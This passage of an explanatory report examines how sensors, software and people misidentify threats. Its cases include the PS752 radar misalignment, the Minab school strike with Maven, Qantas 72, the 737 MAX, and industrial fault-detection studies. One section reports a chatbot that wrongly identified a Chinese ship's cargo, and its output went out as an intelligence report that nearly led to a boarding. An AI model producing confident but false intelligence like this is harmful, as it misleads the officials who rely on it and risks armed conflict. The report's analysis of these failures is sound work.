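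In a factual report that July, Iran's civil aviation authority said that the crew of a mobile missile unit had failed to realign its radar with north after moving the unit, which left every direction wrong by 107 degrees. According to Janes (2020), the airliner therefore seemed to be approaching from roughly the south-west rather than from the international airport. The radar was presumably measuring distance correctly. This was a sensor error in the broad sense, although no equipment had broken.

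The operator then reported the contact to his command as a threat. According to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020), nobody replied that it was the flight to Kyiv. Other parts of the armed forces knew what it was. They had taken over approving departures when the alert level rose at about 04:00, and World of Aviation reports that they cleared this flight at 06:10. The aircraft began its take-off a minute later, and FlightGlobal puts the first missile shortly before 06:15. The information that would have saved the aircraft was at most five minutes old and had not reached the operator.

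Procedure required the operator to obtain approval before firing, according to *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, part of the Canadian government's separate analysis. The operator should therefore not have fired without a reply. Another part of the analysis, *Command and Control Failures*, criticises Iran for never explaining where the unit stood in relation to the centres that held the civil flight data. The claim of misalignment also relies on the account of Iran, whose forces fired.

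If that account is correct, fairly simple checks could have exposed the error. A misaligned radar shifts every track by the same angle, so the crew could have found the error by comparing the track of any one airliner with its known position. The misidentified airliner also had a working transponder, and the misalignment would not have affected its signal or the height reading. The false direction was easier to believe because it pointed roughly towards Iraq, a plausible origin for an American attack.

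### A chatbot's report about a Chinese ship

Two events of 2026 involved newer software. In one, a false report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, according to a September article by CNN's Katie Bo Lillis and Zachary Cohen, which nuclear-news reprinted as *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). During the war with Iran that spring, a report circulated that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme to or through the Middle East. Four unnamed sources told CNN of plans to intercept it. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were already in the air.

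According to the account of the error, an analyst with a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the result as a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found that AI had helped to produce it and discovered the mistake.

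One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". No official has confirmed any of this, and neither the Pentagon nor the command answered CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. It is also unclear what made the officials look again, which matters for judging whether the next such report would be caught.

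If the account is accurate, the false alarm came from a system with a great deal of world knowledge, not from a sensor misreading the ship. The standard format hid where the conclusion came from, so officers who had learned to trust that format had no obvious reason to doubt it. They caught the error by going back to the material behind the report, much as American officers in 1979 compared their screens with the direct sensor data. They had time to do this because a ship takes days to cross an ocean, whereas a missile battery's crew would have had to act on the first version of the report.

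### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. This was a targeting error rather than a false warning, but it raises the same question of who or what should have noticed the mistake.

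Commercial satellite images reveal part of the intelligence failure. They show walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings by 2018, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Unnamed officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal investigation say that an analyst recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system with no connection to the main database staff used to prepare targets, which continued to list the site as military.

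According to the same officials, some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Palantir's Maven Smart System and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Maven combines information from many sources and helps staff process possible targets. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the time needed for work on target lists fell from hours to minutes. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and nobody from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed this target.

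There is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose to attack the school. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying faults in the intelligence. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that Central Command's head has said people kept the final authority over targets. The reports therefore suggest a narrow role for AI, which sped up the work while people assumed it was also performing a check.

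Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By the autumn the Pentagon had still not published them and said the investigation was ongoing. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits the Los Angeles Times with a similar story about the analyst's note. Both accounts trace back to the same unpublished investigation, so they are weaker confirmation than two independent accounts would be.

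After the strike, Palantir reportedly gave Maven new functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag contradictions. A person familiar with the matter said the functions had already found some anomalies, but this claim is second-hand and includes no figures for false flags or missed errors. Comparing a record with newer evidence is at least the right task, and staff had apparently thought the software was already doing it.

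### Knowledge in the wrong place

| Case | What went wrong | Time to check | What would have exposed it | Where that information was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Classification; use of context; people misreported correct sensor data | Under 4 minutes | The aircraft was climbing | On consoles in the same room |
| Patriot, 2003 | Classification; failed identification signals | Not public | The aircraft were friendly | With other coalition forces |
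| PS752, 2020 | Sensor alignment; missing context | Under 4 minutes from take-off | The armed forces had cleared the flight | With military controllers |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Classification | About a minute between the first and last shots | The contacts were friendly | On a display elsewhere in the group |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Classification of the cargo by a chatbot | Enough, just | What the intelligence on the manifest supported | In the material behind the report |
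| Minab, 2026 | Out-of-date context; a rushed process | Minutes for work that once took hours | The building was a school | In another database and in public images |

In all six cases, a person or machine already had information that contradicted the error. This weakens the argument that machines are dangerous here mainly because they lack human knowledge of the world, since the people who fired also lacked the relevant knowledge or had access to it and did not use it. A learned system in their place would have needed the same connections to that information. On the Vincennes and near Tehran, a simple consistency check might have helped it more than a broad understanding of Iranian intentions.

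Broad understanding can also do harm. The crews at Tehran and on the Vincennes had good reasons to expect an attack, and Bayes' rule allows for that through a higher base rate. But errors arise when expectation also shapes the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds that a contact is an attacker are 1 to 1,000 on a quiet day, and that a gun battle and fresh warnings justify raising them fiftyfold, to 1 to 20. If descending towards the ship is 40 times as common among attackers as among departing airliners, an accurate report of a descent raises the odds to 2 to 1. But if a tense operator would report a descent whatever the aircraft was doing, his report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the odds should stay at 1 to 20. A crew that believes him counts the tension twice, first in the base rate and again in his report.

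Software that reads height from a radar would not make that mistake, but a language model could make a version of it if it received the intelligence warnings and a report by someone who had already read them, and treated the two as independent.

### What stays out of the record

Most of these cases became public because people died. The Gettysburg case became public because the Navy had shot down its own aircraft, and the Chinese ship case because someone disclosed it. The nuclear alarms are selected in the opposite way, since none of them led to a launch. Neither set can show how often people with context correct a machine, because correct engagements seldom lead to an inquiry and a crew that relabels a contact in ten seconds has little reason to report it.

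The Vincennes tapes record one such contact, an Iranian C-130 transport that took off from Bandar Abbas as the ship was launching its missiles. An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", but nobody fired at it. If the ship had not shot down the airliner, nobody outside the Navy would have heard of the C-130. The published findings give only one sentence to an encounter the day before, in which another American ship warned off an Iranian F-14.

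Misses are easier to identify afterwards when they kill people. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone hit an American command post in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. According to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, the Army found that defenders had intercepted most of the attack but never detected this drone. The miss therefore did not depend on how reluctant the defenders were to fire.

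A missed attack can still make the next false alarm more likely. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake, and the United States then revised its rules of engagement to stress that commanders need not wait for an enemy to shoot first. Fogarty listed the attack on the Stark among the reasons Rogers fired.

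## Sensor faults and strange inputs in aircraft, satellites and cars

Armed forces rarely publish how many contacts their crews judged correctly. Airlines count their flight hours, and after a serious accident public investigators explain in detail what the software did. Civil cases can therefore show both how and how often faults get past checks.

### Two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, suddenly pitched nose-down at 37,000 feet, then did so again, less violently, under three minutes later. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, many because they were not wearing seat belts and hit the ceiling. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, one of the aircraft's three air-data units had begun sending false values, and the flight computers had acted on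 them.

The values that did the damage were for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it grows too large the wing stalls, so the computers push the nose down to prevent this. With three sensors, engineers would normally use the middle value, which a single wild reading cannot shift. Airbus had a reason not to, as the ATSB explains. Two of the three sensors sat close together on the right side of the fuselage, where a sideways slip through the air could mislead both and let them outvote the correct sensor on the left. On a test flight in December 1991, the two right-hand sensors were briefly wrong together and the computers rejected the left-hand one. Airbus redesigned the filter to deal with this common cause:

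1. The computer used the average of sensor 1 (left) and sensor 2 (right), and limited how fast that average could change.
2. If either sensor strayed too far from the middle value of all three, the computer held the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. If a sensor stayed wrong for more than one second, the computer rejected its unit for the rest of the flight.
4. After 1.2 seconds, the computer took a fresh average. For that one reading it applied no speed limit and did not check for a stray sensor.

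The last step is safe if a faulty sensor either recovers within a second or stays wrong and loses its vote. It is not safe if the sensor recovers and then fails again just as the 1.2 seconds run out. Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation with these values:

| Moment | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Value the computer used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | About 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
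| During the next 1.2 seconds | A spike, then normal | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| At 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26°, the unchecked average |
| After the second spike | Normal | 2.3° | Falling slowly from 26° |

The speed limit applied again after the bad reading and slowed the return to the true value. For about 1.8 seconds the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

An airliner's angle of attack in level cruise cannot jump from 2 degrees to 50 in a fraction of a second. Airbus's engineers built this knowledge into the software by limiting how fast the reading could change, but an exception they had also written suspended the limit at the wrong moment. A backup computer took over after the first dive, but it ran the same algorithm and commanded the second.

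The safety assessment, more than 2,000 pages long, had found only one way for false angles to force the nose down, which was for two units to fail at once. Airbus put the chance of that below one in a billion per flight hour. Its engineers had considered spikes, but in their experience a flight produced very few, if any. The unit's maker had not foreseen the fault, and had not designed the unit's self-tests to detect it.

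The ATSB counted one such dive in over 28 million flight hours, which met the certification standard for a failure of this severity (at most one per 10 million hours). Nobody could have confirmed Airbus's stricter figure by flying, because showing that a failure is rarer than one in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without one, by the earlier rule for records without failures. That is roughly a hundred times what the fleet had flown. The air-data fault appeared three times in 128 million hours of operation. Two of the three cases, in 2006 and 2008, involved the same unit, but Airbus did not know about the 2006 case before the accident.

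Airbus removed the 1.2-second memory. According to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, the new software also monitors each sensor for erratic behaviour and rejects an inconsistent unit for the rest of the flight.

### One sensor and a repeated command

Boeing's 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but its automatic trim function, MCAS, used only one at a time. Faulty readings from the sensor in use contributed to two crashes, which killed all 189 people on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and all 157 on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019.

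According to the American aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), a false high angle made MCAS tilt the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. The pilots corrected this with a switch. When they released it, MCAS reset, waited five seconds and tilted the stabiliser again by a fixed amount, whatever its position. On the Lion Air flight this happened 24 times before the pilots lost control, according to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*.

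The second sensor was working, so comparing the two would have revealed the fault. The aircraft had a warning for such a disagreement, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. Other instruments could also have revealed the fault, because in calm air with the wings level, the angle of attack is roughly the angle of the nose minus the angle of the climb. If the nose is 8 degrees up and the aircraft is climbing at 5 degrees, the angle of attack must be near 3 degrees, and a sensor reading of 23 is wrong. The pilots had the instruments to work this out, but they were also dealing with several other cockpit effects of the same faulty sensor.

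AIN's *NTSB Finds More Problems with Final Report on ET Max Crash* (2023) reports that investigators disagree about why the Ethiopian sensor failed. Ethiopia's investigators blamed electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production, while the American NTSB thought an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. The Lion Air sensor was a miscalibrated replacement, and nobody had noticed the error when it was repaired. A rule that the two sensors must agree would have worked for all three causes, so a designer did not need to foresee any of them.

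After the first crash, the FAA relied on pilots to handle the next fault, ordering them to follow a revised procedure if the stabiliser ran away. The second crash came four months later. The FAA then required that safe flight not depend on how quickly a crew carries out an emergency procedure, which is a stricter standard than having a person in the loop.

The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors, acts once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to counter it. When the sensors disagree, software cannot tell which is right, so MCAS now switches off, as Leeham News explains. The Airbus case shows that it helps to limit a command as well as check it. The filter's false alarm could move the elevators by only 10 degrees, and the functions responsible could not force such a dive close to the ground. The ATSB thought a worse outcome very unlikely.

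### Low ozone that looked like a broken instrument

In a popular story about the Antarctic ozone hole, NASA's software deleted the low readings, and NASA noticed the hole only after British scientists had announced it in May 1985. Bhartia and McPeters deny both claims in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018). They worked on the data at NASA, so they have a reputation to defend, but their account includes dates that others can check.

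The satellite measured ultraviolet sunlight scattered back from the atmosphere. The software estimated the amount of ozone by comparing these readings with 21 standard profiles, based largely on balloon and ground measurements. The profiles ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units, the usual measure of the ozone overhead. The software could not reliably process values far outside that range, so it flagged them as suspect but did not delete them.

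NASA was about nine months behind with its processing and reached the data for October 1983 in June 1984. The team noticed the flagged readings within hours. They first suspected the instrument, which was reasonable, since the satellite was years past its design life and scientists expected ozone to decline by only about 1% a decade. They soon ruled out an instrument fault. RealClimate (2017) adds that readings from the rest of the world were normal, which would be unlikely if the sensor were failing.

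The team then checked a second sensor of a different kind, as a missile-warning officer would. The ground station at the South Pole, which they trusted, showed about 300 units, roughly twice the satellite's figure. The ground station was wrong, presumably because of an operator's mistake, and its values were later retracted. NASA's scientists waited for the next Antarctic spring, when new data from the same station agreed with the satellite. In December 1984 they submitted a summary for a conference, five months before the British paper appeared.

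The Halley Bay station had better evidence. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey had written to another NASA centre about the station's readings, which were near 200 units. There is no record that his letter reached the satellite team, who had not yet processed that month's data anyway.

Here a real event looked like a sensor error, and the second sensor made the mistake more convincing. The same could happen with a missile warning. The earlier worked example assumed that the radar misses only 1% of real attacks, so an empty screen divided the odds of an attack by about 100. If an undetected fault raised the miss rate to 10%, an empty screen would divide the odds by only about 10, and officers would dismiss the warning too confidently. They would also have much less time to find out than NASA's team, which could wait about four months.

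### The Moon as a yellow light

In July 2021 a Tesla driver posted a video of his car mistaking the low Moon for a yellow traffic light and repeatedly trying to slow down. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Feature Mistakes Moon For Yellow Traffic Light* reproduces his post. Despite its name, the feature was driver assistance that a person had to supervise. A driver's clip is much weaker evidence than an accident report, and it does not show which part of the image misled the software. Levin reported in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* that billboards and Burger King signs had caused similar errors for other owners.

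The car's error resembles the Moon alarm of 1960, but the radar followed rules written by its designers, while the car's software had learned from examples what a traffic light looks like. The Moon and a traffic light are easy to confuse in a single picture, because a lamp 30 centimetres wide looks as large as the Moon from about 33 metres away, and a low Moon is often yellow.

The car could tell the lamp from the Moon by moving, because after one second at 50 kilometres an hour the lamp would look about 1.7 times as wide, while the Moon would look the same. An almanac would also work, as it would have in 1960, because a car that knows its position, its heading and the time can calculate where the Moon is.

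A detailed map offers a more general check, since a light where the map shows no junction is probably not a traffic light. But maps go out of date, and a car that relied on one too heavily might ignore a temporary signal at roadworks. A second type of sensor would help with the Moon, because a laser scanner would get no echo from it. It would help much less in another case, mentioned in Futurism's *Lunar Traffic Law*, in which a Tesla followed a lorry carrying traffic lights. Those lights were real, so a laser would confirm them, just as radar confirmed the Norwegian research rocket of 1995. The car had to recognise them as cargo. A model trained on both text and images may well have learned that lorries carry traffic lights, but it would have to apply that knowledge before the car braked.

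### Seven thousand dark signals

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city (Fortune, 2025). Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle, and drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars could already handle dark signals. They treat each one as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that Saturday. But a car may also request confirmation of its choice from staff. Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

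That can happen quickly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 500 cars each reach a dark signal every two minutes and ask for help one time in five. Together they send 50 requests a minute. If staff can answer 30, about 50 cars will be waiting after three minutes, and the next one will wait more than a minute and a half. With a single broken signal, the same staff would answer almost at once. Handing doubtful cases to people works when the doubts arise independently, but here one power cut caused them all. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, which could cut cars off from the people meant to help them.

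Waymo's remedy is to give the cars information about regional outages as an input, so that they have the context to cross more decisively. To one car, a dark signal could be a broken lamp or a fault in its own camera, but a known power cut explains every dark signal in the district. The change seems sensible, though Waymo published no test of it. It also didn't report how many requests the cars made or how many cars got stuck, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate from the 7,000 successful crossings.

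### What rules miss and what training misses

Written rules caught the faults that their designers had foreseen. Airbus's filter could handle a stuck sensor, a drifting one and a single spike. It failed on a pattern outside the engineers' experience, much as a learned system can fail on an input outside its training distribution. A network trained on the fleet's pre-2008 records would probably have failed too, because those records contained almost no examples of that fault.

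Training can prepare a system for variations that nobody would think to write down, such as the many ways a traffic light can look in rain or at dusk. The system may still fail on something as ordinary as the Moon if the Moon looks more like a traffic light than like anything the developers labelled as harmless. Researchers can measure this weakness more systematically by testing fault detectors in the laboratory than by studying accidents.

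The two kinds of system also differ in how they can be corrected after a failure. Investigators could follow the Airbus algorithm line by line, reproduce the dive and identify the step to remove. Tesla's engineers could add pictures of the Moon to the training data and test the result, but that would not show them which other round yellow objects might fool the network. Designers can combine the two, for example by letting a learned system identify objects and a written rule reject any traffic light whose position keeps matching the Moon's. Such a rule helps only if it is switched on. Boeing had thought of comparing the 737 MAX's sensors, but on many of the aircraft the comparison produced no warning.

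### No enemy, many trials and somewhere to stop

The Airbus flaw was tolerable partly because two spikes 1.2 seconds apart almost never occur by chance. An enemy who knew the algorithm and could reach the sensor would send exactly that pattern, and no one could estimate how often from 28 million quiet hours. Similarly, a billboard with a stop sign printed on it is a nuisance when an advertiser puts it up, but someone could also design one as a weapon to stop a convoy.

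Engineers of civilian systems also find out quickly whether they were right. Thousands of flights land every day, Waymo's cars met 7,000 dark traffic signals in a single day, and even the ozone scientists could check another October's measurements. An air-defence network gets frequent practice at recognising airliners but little at recognising real attacks, and a nuclear warning system gets no practice at recognising a real attack.

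Most civil systems have a harmless fallback. MCAS can switch off, and a driverless taxi can pull over, although one that stops in the middle of a junction may block a fire engine. A ship's crew with a missile 100 seconds away has no such fallback, and a state that plans to launch on warning has given up the one it had.

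## Experiments on telling a faulty sensor from a real event

Accident investigators see the errors that got past every check, but experimenters can insert faults into a data stream and count how many a detector catches and how many real events it mistakes for faults. Gupchup, Sharma and colleagues (2019), in *The Perils of Detecting Measurement Faults in Environmental Monitoring Networks*, did this with data from sensors they had placed at turtle nests in a Maryland wetland in 2007. The sensors recorded soil moisture and the temperature inside their own boxes every ten minutes for five months. A weather station about 700 metres away recorded 21 major rain events, totalling 158 hours.

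They tested two methods of finding faults. The first used simple rules. One rule labelled a reading faulty if it differed from the previous reading by more than a set amount. Another labelled all the readings in a six-hour period faulty if they varied much more or much less than usual.

The second method was a regression, which predicts each sensor's reading from a neighbour's:

predicted reading at sensor i = β0 + β1 × (reading at sensor j)

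The researchers fitted β0 and β1 to a month of clean data and set a threshold above 95% of that month's prediction errors. They then counted a reading as faulty if its error exceeded the threshold for enough of its neighbours. Nobody knew which of the remaining readings were faulty, so the researchers added artificial faults, putting sudden jumps in 1.5% of readings and long stretches of noise in another 6.5%.

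| Results of the regression | Rain readings labelled as faults | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Soil moisture | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Box temperature | 0.3% | 77.2% |

For soil moisture, the regression labelled half of the faults as faulty, but also nearly half of the rain. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 1.1, and the label gave almost no information about whether a fault or rain had occurred. For box temperature the ratio was about 76, but the regression labelled fewer than one fault in four. Much of the trouble came from the soil, which varies from place to place. One sensor reacted far less than two others to the same rain, so readings from neighbouring sensors differed during real events as well as during faults.

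Retuning the rules reduced one kind of error but increased the other. A rule that requires a larger jump before flagging a fault accepts more of the readings taken during rain but misses more faults. Even then, it mislabelled many readings from the first half hour of rain, which scientists most want. The variability rule did worse on soil moisture, which barely changes except when it rains, so a setting loose enough to accept rain let most faults through. On box temperature, a looser setting sharply reduced the number of rain readings mislabelled but tripled the share of faults missed.

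In soil-moisture readings, the start of a shower looks exactly like a sudden fault until the soil begins to dry gradually. Gupchup and colleagues therefore called for detectors that hold back suspicious readings and compare them with the known signature of an event. A soil scientist loses nothing by waiting, but an intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour, which leaves little time to wait.

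### Residuals and the limits of a single sensor

Most later methods compare a reading with what a model of the system predicts. The difference is the residual:

r = x − x̂

Here x is the measured value and x̂ is the predicted one. In the turtle study, the model was a neighbouring sensor. Engineers can instead use the laws of physics, a network trained on normal data, or both. A large residual shows only that the reading differs from the prediction. The sensor may be wrong, the world may have changed, or the model may be inaccurate.

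In *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, Klymenko (2026) tries to separate three causes of a strange reading: a real change, a faulty instrument, and data corrupted on the way to the software. In missile warning, these would be a real launch, a broken satellite and something like the test data of 1979.

Suppose the gauge in a water tank jumps by 5 centimetres. Either the water has risen or the gauge has begun to read 5 centimetres too high. Both would produce the same readings, and Klymenko proves that no test on those readings alone can tell the two apart better than chance. The proof applies to simple rules and to neural networks of any size.

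Knowing how strong the pump is can be enough to tell a faulty gauge from a real change in level. The pump in Klymenko's simulated tank can change the level by at most 0.075 centimetres a second, so a real rise of 5 centimetres takes more than a minute. If the reading rises that far in ten seconds, the gauge is faulty. In general, if a quantity can change by at most ρ between readings, a step of size a over m readings can be real only if |a| ≤ m × ρ.

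This check fails when a gauge drifts slowly, because the pump could have raised the water at the same speed. A second instrument that measures a different quantity, the rate at which the level changes, solves this problem. If the gauge drifts by 0.01 centimetres a second, after 100 seconds its reading will be a centimetre away from the level calculated by adding up the measured rates. The random errors in those rates will typically have added up to only a quarter of a centimetre.

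Klymenko tested these ideas with written rules built around standard statistical detectors, not with a learned system. The tests inserted events into simulated data from the tank and a heated vessel, and into recordings from a real water-circulation rig. The table gives the share of events that the software detected and assigned to the right cause.

| True cause | Simulation, one instrument | Simulation, two instruments | Recorded signals, one instrument |
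|---|---|---|---|
| Real change | 83.0% | 87.5% | 59.3% |
| Instrument fault | 79.2% | 96.7% | 62.9% |
| Corrupted data | 99.1% | 99.1% | 79.1% |

The software identified the gauge as the cause of only 2 of the 207 drifts it detected with one instrument, but 198 of 213 with two. When Klymenko removed the limit on how fast the quantity could change, the share of sudden gauge errors that the software attributed correctly fell from 99.1% to zero.

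The recorded signals were harder partly because they sometimes changed faster than the declared limit. The software detected 112 real shifts in level but misclassified 24 of them as instrument faults. A warning system with the same weakness might mistake a missile for a sensor fault if the missile accelerated faster than the system's designers thought possible.

The software took a median of 43 seconds to reach a verdict. Halving the period over which it collected evidence reduced this to 23 seconds and lowered correct attribution only slightly, from 91.2% to 88.7%. False alarms were a bigger problem. On the rig's own anomalies, the software raised 46 false alarms an hour, compared with 11 for a simple baseline that flags unusually large deviations. The paper acknowledges that the benchmark may have favoured the method, since Klymenko designed both.

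### What is lost without the physics

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026), in *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, combined a learned classifier with a physical model. They simulated an oil site with four wells and 15 instruments. The classifier had to decide whether the readings were normal or distorted by a fault, the weather or an attacker falsifying sensor data. Real changes, such as an operator adjusting a valve, counted as normal, so a system that treated every change as an error would have scored badly.

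The physical model has twelve relations, including one that requires the flows from the wells to add up to the flow in the pipe they feed. If the well meters read 10, 12, 8 and 15 units and the pipe meter reads 38, the totals differ by 7 and one of the five meters is probably wrong. The pressure and flow at each well must also satisfy a relation, and if only the fourth well's readings violate it, that well's instruments are probably faulty. A leak could also make the totals differ, but none of the simulated wells leaked.

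The researchers measured performance with F1, which combines the share of true cases that a system finds with the share of its labels that are correct. A perfect score is 1. Averaged over the four labels and three simulated sites, the classifier scored 0.818. It scored 0.820 with the physical model alone, 0.768 with a model learned purely from normal data, and 0.579 with neither. These figures exclude periods when the disturbance was too small to see. Including those periods lowers the main result at the first site to 0.723.

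Knowledge of the weather seemed to matter much less. Removing the features that linked residuals to temperature and dust lowered the score by only 0.02, but this probably understates the value of context, because the physical model still used the air temperature to predict the temperature at each well. The simulator also followed the same kinds of equation as the physical model, which gave the model an advantage it would lack in a real oilfield.

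Faults and attacks were the hardest to tell apart. The classifier labelled about 16% of fault periods as attacks and 14% of attack periods as faults. It detected attacks after a median of 1.7 hours, but identified only 42% of them as attacks at that point and 73% six hours later.

Aljumaily and colleagues then assigned a penalty to each mistake, with a much larger penalty for a missed attack than for an unnecessary call to the security team. Acting on the most probable cause led to about twice the penalty of treating every alarm as an attack. Referring doubtful cases to an analyst led to a lower penalty than either, and waiting six hours lowered it further. But they chose the penalties themselves, assumed the analyst would resolve 95% of attacks, and set no penalty for the delay.

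*An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft* shows a similar gain from residuals.

In that 2026 paper, a classifier identified aircraft faults with 99.0% accuracy from residuals alone and 85.0% from raw readings alone. When a learned network supplied the predictions, its errors made the residuals noisier, and accuracy from residuals alone fell to 94.8%. The classifier only had to distinguish between faults, so the result shows that residuals help identify which part has failed, but not that they help recognise a real external event.

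Heart monitors in intensive care are closer to the warning problem, because each alarm is either true or false. A patient's movement can disturb the electrical signal so that it resembles ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Blood pressure and pulse sensors work on other principles, so their readings can contradict the electrical signal, much as a radar can contradict an infrared satellite. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (2026) reports that training a network to reconstruct these signals under physical constraints raised its score by 3.37 points, while reconstruction without the constraints raised it by 2.45. The difference is small, because the margins of error reach two or three points when labelled examples are scarce. Removing the pulse sensor lowered the score by 4.85 points and removing the blood pressure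 sensor lowered it by 1.33, though these two figures come from a single run.

| Study | What the researchers removed | Measure | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klymenko | Limit on the speed of change | Sudden gauge errors attributed correctly | 99.1% | 0% |
| Klymenko | Second instrument | Detected drifts attributed correctly | 93% | 1% |
| Aljumaily and colleagues | Physical and learned models | Average F1 | 0.818 | 0.579 |
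| Aljumaily and colleagues | Links between residuals and weather | Average F1 | 0.818 | 0.797 |
| General aviation aircraft | Residuals | Accuracy | 95.9% | 85.0% |

A sensor error can also turn into a real event if an automatic controller acts on it. *OperAItor* (2026) describes a monitor for a simulated chemical plant that learns which readings normally rise and fall together. It confirmed within a minute that a pressure reading was false, because the reading no longer fitted the others. About half an hour after the fault began, the plant's controls had responded to the false reading enough to disturb the process itself. The monitor confirmed a stopped pump and a loss of cooling within two minutes, but took 8.5 minutes to confirm a valve that was failing gradually. Many of its misdiagnoses involved causes with similar early symptoms, such as a blocked vent and a biased pressure sensor.

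### Written knowledge and language models

Gupchup and colleagues wanted to give software knowledge of what real events look like. One way to do this is to record what experts know. In *Exploring Data and Knowledge combined Anomaly Explanation of Multivariate Industrial Data*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021) turned experts' descriptions of power-plant problems, including broken sensors, into sets of expected symptoms. They caution that such knowledge is always incomplete and ambiguous. A known fault reliably produces its main symptoms, but those symptoms do not prove the fault because they may have another cause.

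*CyPhERS*, a system that Müller, Bao and colleagues (2023) tested on a laboratory water network, compares patterns of odd readings and network traffic with a library of signatures. It gives the operator a probable cause when a pattern matches a signature, but otherwise it may be able to report only that something is abnormal, leaving the operator to work out the cause.

*AgenticTwin* (Hasan, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) added language models to this kind of system. A simulated copy of the monitored system, called a digital twin, predicts the next readings from earlier ones and from known physical relations. A classifier receives the readings, the predictions and the differences between them, and labels any fault. The language models act only after this step. They explain the cause, find similar past cases and recommend a repair, using a written knowledge base of four fault types.

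The researchers inserted spikes, slow drifts, frozen values and replays of old data into eight months of temperature, dew point and humidity readings from a weather station in Jena, Germany. The best classifier achieved an F1 of 0.98 when at most one fault occurred at a time and 0.94 when several could coincide. The task was easier than many because temperature and dew point together determine relative humidity. At 20°C with a dew point of 10°C, for example, the relative humidity must be about 53%, so a reading of 80% means that at least one of the three values is wrong.

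Hasan and colleagues counted storms and cold fronts as normal and did not score them separately. Their best classifier seldom labelled normal readings as faults. But abrupt weather may fill only a few hours of the record, so the classifier could do well on average and still often mistake such weather for a fault. Gupchup and colleagues found this kind of failure, with many of the mistakes coming in the first half hour of rain.

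The knowledge base raised the language models' average diagnosis score from 0.69 to 0.84. The smallest model improved from 0.48 to 0.64, and GPT-5.5, the strongest, from 0.89 to 0.96. These scores measure how closely an answer resembles a reference answer that another language model wrote using the same knowledge base. A model that copied phrases from the knowledge base would therefore have scored higher without reasoning better.

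Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.93 on diagnosis when that was its only task, but 0.70 when the prompt also asked it to find earlier cases and propose a repair. It had the knowledge base both times, so access to the right information did not guarantee a correct diagnosis. None of these results show whether a language model could overrule a false alarm, because the classifier had already flagged a fault.

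### New sites and informed attackers

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) compared detectors on one simulated process and one at a real plant, using disturbances designed by an attacker and allowing a fixed rate of false alarms. Detection rates in the simulation did not predict those at the plant, where neural networks had the lowest rates. However, detectors that ranked higher on one process tended to rank higher on the other, so simulation could still help engineers choose between them. Both processes ran almost entirely in a steady state, which is an easier setting than a crisis.

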